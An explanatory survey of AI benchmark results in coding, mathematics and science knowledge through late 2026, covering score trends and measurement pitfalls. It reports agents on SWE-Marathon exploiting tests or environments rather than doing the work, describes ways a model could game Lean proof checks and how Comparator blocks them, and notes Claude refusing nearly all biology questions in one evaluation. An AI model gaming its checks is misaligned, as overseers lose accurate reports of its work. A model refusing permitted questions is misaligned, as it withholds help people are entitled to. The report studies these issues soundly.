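Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of work than fixing code, all done through a terminal, a window in which users control a computer by typing commands. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as compiling software, training a model or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task contains an instruction, an isolated computing environment, tests that check whether the job is done, and a sample solution that shows it is possible. *Every benchmark is broken* reports that each task received an average of three hours of human review.

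OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 64% on version 2.0 in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding*, 2025). By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 88.8% on version 2.1, or 91.9% with several agents working together (R&D World, *Agentic coding benchmark*, 2026). The harness also affected scores here. GPT-5.5 scored 88% in OpenAI's tests but about 81% in the harness Anthropic used.

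Later versions contain much harder tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 led version 3.0 with only 43.5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported version 4.0 scores of 57.9% for the new model and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same Sol model scored more than twice as high on version 2.1, so a chart that joined the versions into one line would falsely show a steep drop in performance.

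Coding skills do not necessarily improve together, so models can also be close on one coding test and far apart on another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, another software engineering benchmark, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, it scored 19.1%, about a third of Astra's result.

### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR launched in June 2026, contains some of the longest coding tasks. The model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original and read the documentation and sample tests, but has no internet access. The 25 target programs range from small utilities to interpreters and tools for bioinformatics.

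Hundreds or thousands of tests then check that the new program's output exactly matches the original's. On average, 34% of these tests are hidden from the model, so it cannot succeed by storing a table of expected answers. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

*An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on MirrorCode at launch, 56%, but that no model could rebuild the most complex programs. The benchmark's developers, quoted by Import AI (2026), say leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. If both figures come from the same set-up, the odds of success roughly tripled in a year. This is slower than the SWE-bench Verified estimate, but MirrorCode's tasks vary enormously in size, which alone slows the rise in scores.

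The best-known result is Opus 4.7's reconstruction of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. The model took 14 hours and cost $251 to run. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they did not solve the task under the benchmark's rule, although Epoch considers them near-perfect.

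The models' training data probably included the original code of many target programs. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore does not appear to explain most of the results, but Epoch cannot rule out some effect.

Epoch's regularly updated leaderboard excludes the small programs and allows each attempt up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). The launch paper included the small programs and allowed 1 billion tokens for most tasks, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Epoch still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

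ProgramBench, a similar test that Meta released in May 2026, shows how much such choices matter. It also has models rebuild programs they can run but not read. ProgramBench (2026) reports that the best model fully solved 0.5% of the 200 tasks and passed at least 95% of the tests on a further 13.5%. Models get only six hours and a thousand steps, and the targets include very large programs such as the database SQLite. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, models must also discover some required behaviour that the documentation leaves out. MirrorCode supplies sample tests and a far larger budget, so it better measures what models can build from a precise specification when cost is a minor concern.

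Models do worse on some other long projects. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), frontier agents solved fewer than 30% of the 20 tasks and used an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. In 13.8% of attempts, they tried to exploit the environment or the tests instead of doing the work as intended.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

A program can pass every test and still be hard to read or maintain. To measure this, METR had four open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches that the projects had already accepted, so METR expressed the models' results as a share of that baseline.

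METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that, after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. The models' scores fell by about 24 percentage points on average. Some patches had poor style or ignored a project's conventions, while others failed to fix the issue or broke other code. METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on ability, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review.

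It is less clear whether the share of patches that maintainers would accept rose more slowly than test scores. METR estimated that it rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is far too uncertain to show a difference in speed. The study also ends with models from September 2025. Some of the later models improved mainly in code quality, which test scores don't measure.

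Models still score much lower on newer, stricter benchmarks than on SWE-bench. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026 but 29.3% on FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark that applies production standards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In September, OpenAI listed the same model at 53.5% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1. The benchmark version had changed, so the rise cannot be read as three months of progress.

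Maintenance is even harder when a model has to keep building on its own code. SlopCodeBench, from Snorkel AI, tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. GPT-6 Astra completed 69% of the stages by the most lenient measure but only 16% by the strictest. Private company code also remains difficult. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led the Real-SWE benchmark with 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so this figure depends heavily on which companies agreed to license their code.

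## Mathematics, from contest problems to open conjectures

Like coding benchmarks, mathematics benchmarks were repeatedly saturated and replaced, but their difficulty rose much further. In 2021 the best models failed most high-school contest problems. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. By then models had solved nearly all of the hardest question sets, and evidence of progress came from open problems instead. These have no answer key, and it is much harder to measure a rate of progress from them.

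### School problems and contests

OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021. It contains about 8,500 primary-school word problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of arithmetic and has a single number as its answer. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023, already close to saturation.

MATH, from the same year, has 12,500 problems from American high-school contests. The grading program converts answers to a standard form, so 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same. The best model solved about 7% of the problems in 2021. Among the few people tested, a doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 90%. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, reached about 95% on a 500-problem subset in September 2024.

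The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder. Its 15 questions have whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works, and a new exam each year limits contamination. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o averaged 12% on that year's exam and o1 averaged 74%, a 20-fold difference in the odds of success. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the 2025 exam.

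Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad must write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result. However, people first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. A year later an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems for 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Olympiad judges graded Google's solutions, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

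### FrontierMath before and after reasoning models

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of problems written by professional mathematicians, in November 2024, when no leading model could solve even 2% of them. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The base set, Tiers 1–3, now has 295 problems, and Tier 4 adds 43 exceptionally difficult ones. The model can reason at length and run Python code, then submits a short program that returns its answer, often an integer or an algebraic expression, with no partial credit.

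| Model | Released | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 2% | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 9% | – |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 19% | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25% | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | – | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | – | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 87.8% (v2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 97.6% (v2) |

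The Tiers 1–3 scores cover the periods before and after reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose from 1% to 2% between June and October 2024, then by 23 points in less than ten months. The pace before o1 is very uncertain because a score of 1% or 2% represents only three to six solved problems.

A cleaner comparison comes from April 2025, when OpenAI released two models within two days of each other. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 6%. The reasoning model o4-mini scored between 10% and 19% in different runs, so its best run had nearly four times the odds of success. The two models also differ in size and other aspects of training, but they were released too close together for general progress over time to explain the gap.

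FrontierMath shows that jump clearly, but it provides little evidence that progress also became steadily faster afterward. GPT-4.1's 6% was already a large proportional gain on the 1% of ten months earlier, larger in odds than the gain from o1 to GPT-5. Epoch's combined mathematics index covers a longer period and is better evidence for the acceleration.

Tier 4 scores from before and after June 2026 are not directly comparable. That month Epoch issued version 2, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version, or 18 of 48 problems. If it got no credit for any of the 19 flawed problems, it solved about 60% of the sound ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83% on version 2 would then be a threefold gain in the odds of solving a problem, rather than the eightfold gain the published scores suggest. Scores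 on such a small set are also noisy. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved a different set of six problems in each of two runs.

GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% matches 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch keeps private. OpenAI describes the benchmark as saturated.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 FrontierMath questions. OpenAI also has 28 of the original Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch withholds the other 20. OpenAI's models did worse on the Tier 4 problems it can see than on the withheld ones, the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 18% on the shared problems and 50% on the withheld ones, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% and 55%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set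 a new record on FrontierMath*, although on Tiers 1–3 it did somewhat better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Claude Fable 5's 87.8% is also hard to attribute to access, since only OpenAI has access to the problems.

### Checking answers and checking proofs

A benchmark scored by final answers can only contain questions its authors can already answer. FrontierMath's corrections show that authors can get the answers to hard questions wrong. A model can also reach the right answer by relying on a pattern it has not proved.

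Expert graders can judge written proofs, but the work is slow and has to be repeated for every new system. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, which tests AI on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees on each submission. They gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

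Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, offers an automatic alternative. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. Most proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and established theorems. People still need to confirm that the code states the intended theorem, but that statement may be a few lines long even when the proof has millions. Because the kernel accepts any valid proof, open problems need no answer key, so testing can continue after question sets saturate.

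A model rewarded for passing the check might still pass it without proving the intended theorem, by proving a similar but easier statement, changing a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial, or assuming the result as an axiom. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, compiles the submission in isolation, compares its statement and definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

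The drawback is that proofs can take a lot of work to formalise. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page written proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build from first principles a deep result that the written proof could cite. A test that accepts only Lean proofs may therefore understate mathematical ability.

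Each problem in Epoch's other set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, requires an object that is hard to find but easy for a program to check, rather than a formal proof. One example is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Most open problems require a general proof, so they don't fit this format. Epoch also estimates that 10–40% of the set may have no solution of the required kind.

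The set grew to 50 problems in July 2026. The number counted as solved by AI has depended on Epoch's rules. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported a solved conjecture about hypergraphs, but Epoch later removed that problem because it judged it not notable enough. The change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* provisionally credits AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude found in August. Epoch credited humans with another August solution, to a problem about the Mathieu group M23, because the people who solved it could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases and reclassified several problems.

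### Open problems solved in 2026

The unit distance result in May was the first of several major ones. Adamczewski and Bloom also list a July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps are reversible. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company formulated its results fully in Lean.

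Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. The proof came out only as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Volunteers certified the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions: the formal statement is correct, the library compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the exported proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

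The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of only 76,000 lines that passed the same kind of checks. Mathematicians know that the proof is correct, but are still working out how to explain it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide, still assumes thirteen intermediate statements without proof.

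Four days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI settled how fast the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices must grow with n. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI reached an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October. Many had expected the true value to be 2. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had reduced it to about 2.371. Several researchers have re-proved OpenAI's bound, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit method.

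The November result shows that no method can do better. If a faster algorithm existed, applying it repeatedly could shrink networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. Eventually the networks would be smaller than a separate theorem allows. The accompanying Lean theorem fixes the exponent at 9/4 for calculations without division.

In papers dated December 4, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure, the structure needed for calculus. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many.

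OpenAI gave two arguments, but Morrison (2026) points out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that only one has a Lean proof. The other uses a tool that Morrison helped define, and Morrison has started a public project to formalise it with help from other people's AIs.

### From solved problems to a rate

These results show that AI improved very quickly at mathematics. According to Epoch AI's announcement of the *FrontierMath* open-problem set, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 systems were solving problems designed for top human experts. Less than a year later, they were settling conjectures that had defeated generations of mathematicians.

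A few open problems have a numerical bound that mathematicians had been improving for years. The best known bound on the matrix multiplication exponent fell by about 0.44 in the 55 years after Strassen's method, then by another 0.12 in 2026. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. These bounds can be used to compare human and AI progress on one scale, but people quote them because AI succeeded, and nobody has a matching list of the bounds it tried and failed to improve.

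The same bias affects any count of solved problems. Suppose AI systems solve 10 of the 100 open problems they attempt one month, and 20 of 1,000 the next. The number solved doubles, but the success rate falls from 10% to 2%, and a list of announcements shows only the doubling. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the company's AI-written results as of October 7, covers 188 papers on 103 topics. Readers can't calculate a success rate from it without a record of everything the model attempted.

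Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing partly on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, name further gaps. Companies often leave out the computing cost and how much people guided the work. Some solutions may rely heavily on existing literature. Different models are rarely tested on the same problems, so the date of a solution may reflect when someone first tried AI on the problem rather than when AI first became able to solve it.

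Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom chose in advance. All are significant enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours to work, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. In September 2026 a pre-release GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

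Solving two of 68 problems is compatible with a true success rate between about 0.4% and 10%, so the score alone barely separates Astra from the rest. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, spending over $220,000 in total. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, so those successes were not luck. It solved three more problems at least once and failed every attempt at the remaining 63.

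The low score is consistent with the famous proofs, because a company can spend far more than $300 on a problem, choose which problems to pursue, and guide the work. But the chance that a given model would solve a given hard problem was still small in September, even as the list of solved conjectures grew quickly. Measuring how fast that chance rises will require testing later models on the same 68 problems with the same budget, excluding any problem whose solution was published before a model's training data ended.

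## Scientific knowledge and factual recall

A model can derive most of what it needs to solve a mathematics problem, but science questions also depend on facts it must have learned in training. To find the pH of a 0.1-molar solution of acetic acid, for example, a model has to recall the acid's dissociation constant and then calculate the pH from it. If it cannot recall the constant, it can guess or say that it does not know. Exam benchmarks combine recall, reasoning and declining to answer in one score, although these abilities can improve at quite different speeds.

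### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Kaliaperumal lists scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 91.8% for o1 in late 2024. Random guessing would score about 25%, so these scores overstate how many questions the models could answer without guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, GPT-3 could answer about 25% of the questions, GPT-4 82% and o1, a reasoning model, 89%, so nearly all of the gain came before reasoning models existed.

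The ceiling on MMLU scores is below 100% because some of the answer keys are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions contain an error. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a much higher figure, 31%, for five MMLU subjects, but its chart plots the share of flawed questions among the 50 that a statistical filter ranked as most suspicious, not the error rate for the whole test.

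GPQA (Rein and colleagues, 2023) has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, again with four options. Specialists in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with half an hour or more per question and full use of the web. Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions on which specialists agreed most clearly. GPT-4 scored about 39% on it, GPT-4o 51%, o1 77% in September 2024 and GPT-5.2 92% in December 2025. By May 2026 Epoch AI considered GPQA "clearly saturated".

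Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, and its final version has 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand specialists. The organisers, CAIS and the data company Scale AI, kept only questions that leading models had failed, which partly explains why the first scores were all below 10%. Frontier models then gained 30 percentage points in a year, according to Stanford HAI, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% without tools in November 2025. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicts about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers.

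Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in November 2026, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The headline score combines the two halves, so a rise could come from either.

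### Tests of recall without search

OpenAI built SimpleQA to test recall with as little reasoning as possible. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Each has a single undisputed answer. A grading model marks every response as correct, wrong or not attempted. The last column of this table divides the correct answers by the questions the model attempted:

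| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.6% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47.0% |

The question writers favoured questions that OpenAI's earlier models got wrong, so comparisons with other companies' models are somewhat unfair. Among OpenAI's models, the two reasoning models declined to answer far more often than the other two.

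AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, reports recall and declining separately. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate measures how often it guesses when it does not know the answer. A third figure, the index, runs from −100 to 100. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index* defines it, the index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so it is roughly

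index = % correct − % wrong.

A model can therefore raise its index score without learning any new facts. On an autumn 2026 leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but an index of only 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54 by guessing less. It was not among the top three for accuracy, which means that it got at most 66% right and at most about 12% wrong.

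The hallucination rate is even less informative about knowledge, which leaves accuracy as the only one of the three figures that tracks recall. As of September, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second for accuracy in November, had a rate of 59%.

### Model size, reasoning training and recall

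*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) states the common view that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and later training lets the model use it. If that is right, reasoning training should raise mathematics scores much more than recall scores, while a larger pretrained model should do clearly better on recall.

OpenAI's small models fit the prediction. GPT-4o mini and o1-mini both answered between 8% and 9% of SimpleQA questions correctly, less than a quarter of GPT-4o's score. Reasoning training did not close this gap for o1-mini, but it put the model far ahead of GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, where o1-mini solved 70% of the problems and GPT-4o averaged 12%.

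Pretraining loss allows a closer test. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Anthropic, gives the loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on a general capability index. The SimpleQA and AIME scores come from OpenAI's launch reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | SimpleQA | AIME 2024 |
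|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 38% | 12% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 47% | 74% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 49% | 92% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 63% | 37% |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Between those two models, the AIME score rose from 12% to 92%, but recall rose only from 38% to 49%. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, scored 14 points higher than o3 on recall and 55 points lower on the AIME.

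This reversal is stronger evidence than the size of any single gain, because rescaling the tests could not put the same model first on both. The table also shows that GPT-4.5 solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, so more pretraining helped with mathematics as well as recall.

Comparisons across companies point the same way, but less clearly. At its launch in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, while GPT-5.1 scored 35%. Google reported almost equal scores for the two on the 2025 AIME, 95% and 94%, but scores so close to the maximum leave little room for a difference. Neither Google nor OpenAI publishes the sizes of these models. When xAI's Grok 4 led the first AA-Omniscience accuracy ranking, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that its 3 trillion parameters might explain the lead, but because of the same secrecy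 it could not check how large the rivals were. Within days, Gemini 3 Pro had beaten Grok 4 by 14 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Cheaper models in 2026 were still weak in scientific knowledge. Kaliaperumal compared GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, with GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna scored higher on seven of ten benchmarks of professional and agentic work but lower on GPQA and FrontierMath, so its weakness was not limited to knowledge.

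### How much a parameter can store

A model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers have tried to measure how much each parameter can hold. *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained small language models on invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li drew each person's birthplace, university and employer at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. A birthplace chosen from 200 cities, for instance, carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

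Language models that saw each fact about 1,000 times in training stored around 2 bits of information per parameter, so a birthplace that takes about 8 bits to encode would use about four parameters. This figure held across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. The researchers estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

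Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model could predict only what it had memorised. The two estimates measure different things, because the biography models had to store facts in a form they could retrieve, while these models only had to reproduce the strings.

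Both studies imply that recall capacity grows in proportion to model size. By these estimates, a frontier model with perhaps trillions of parameters has room to spare, so neither study explains why it would miss a third of AA-Omniscience. The more likely limit is how often a fact appears in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when models saw each fact only 100 times, and fell much further when most of the training text was junk. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal and colleagues, 2023) found the same dependence in real models. A model with 176 billion parameters answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten training documents covered the fact, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. "Pretraining scale" therefore covers at least model size and data, and public sources rarely separate the two.

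### Where the split breaks down

Reasoning raises some recall scores. On SimpleQA, o1 scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o with no change in pretraining loss. A model that reasons at length can list several candidates, compare dates and reject an answer that contradicts other facts it has stored. This may be how it retrieves stored facts that it would not have produced immediately. Reasoning seems to help only when the model has stored the relevant facts, since o1-mini's overall score was no better than GPT-4o mini's.

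Search tools nearly eliminate the gap between large and small models. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o with web search scored 90% on SimpleQA and GPT-4o mini with search scored 88%. Without search, the smaller model trailed by 30 points. Recall may therefore matter little for short factual questions when a user's assistant can search the web. It still matters when a model has to identify a fact as relevant before it can look it up, so Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience without tools.

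### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

If recall depends mainly on pretraining, faster progress in pretraining should show up in recall scores. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and proposed that developers adopt the measure as a common standard. The loss (or log-perplexity) is

loss = −average of ln p,

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 41%, and 0.76 to 47%. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8.

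In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other fits put the speedup at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

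Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI had little held-out text to measure loss with and that its models do not all split text into tokens the same way, which affects per-token loss. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly and on different text.

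OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which contains few of the facts that SimpleQA tests. This may matter less than it seems, since Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous set moved closely together across 19 models with public weights. Even so, a model can improve its loss on web text without learning many rare facts, because most words in ordinary text are predictable from grammar and context.

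AA-Omniscience accuracy is the best available record of recall over this period. In early 2026 the top score was 56%, from Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.5, released in April, raised it by one point, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 then scored 65% in the summer, and Fable 5.1 had reached 67% by September. A speed-up in pretraining might produce this near-standstill followed by an eight-point jump, but there is too little data to show one. The record covers only a handful of releases, and Artificial Analysis revised the test along the way. The summer jump also came from Anthropic, while the sharp break in loss was at OpenAI. Gemini 3 Pro's 14-point lead over Grok 4 came before the break, so one large step is not unusual.

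Progress on broader measures did not speed up along with the loss. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. In a preliminary note, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so scores can rise while the loss stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems. As a rough estimate, the ECI scores of Ivanov's models still rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, about half the pace of the best open models. An index like the ECI could therefore hide an acceleration in recall, which only repeated tests of recall on the same questions would reveal.

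### High exam scores and scientific work

Models now score above every human group on GPQA, but the human scores are easier to beat than they sound. Specialists scored 65% in their own field, and people from other fields scored 34%. If the questions were divided evenly among the three sciences, one scientist taking the whole test could expect about 44%. MMLU's "expert" level of 89.8% is an estimate rather than any person's score, based on the 95th percentile of real exams and, where that figure was unavailable, on educated guesses. Both tests reward breadth, which gives a model trained on textbooks in every subject an advantage over any individual.

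The writer of a benchmark question has also already done part of the scientist's job by choosing a problem that has an answer, supplying the relevant information and leaving out most of what is irrelevant. Researchers have to do this themselves, often with ambiguous measurements and no answer key, and may wait months to learn whether an idea worked.

Scores can be much lower on problems that require a longer, original derivation, even when the answers can still be checked against a key. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% on GPQA Diamond but only about 9% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems with checkable answers. Models have improved since, but the best are not equally good at every kind of science. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out research workflows on a computer, but is second to Claude Fable 5.2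 on the hard part of CritPt and on both knowledge tests.

Some Claude scores also combine answers from more than one model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, were routed from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published a second set of results that counted every refusal as a failure, and it recorded refusals on nearly all biology questions.

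## Images, charts and video

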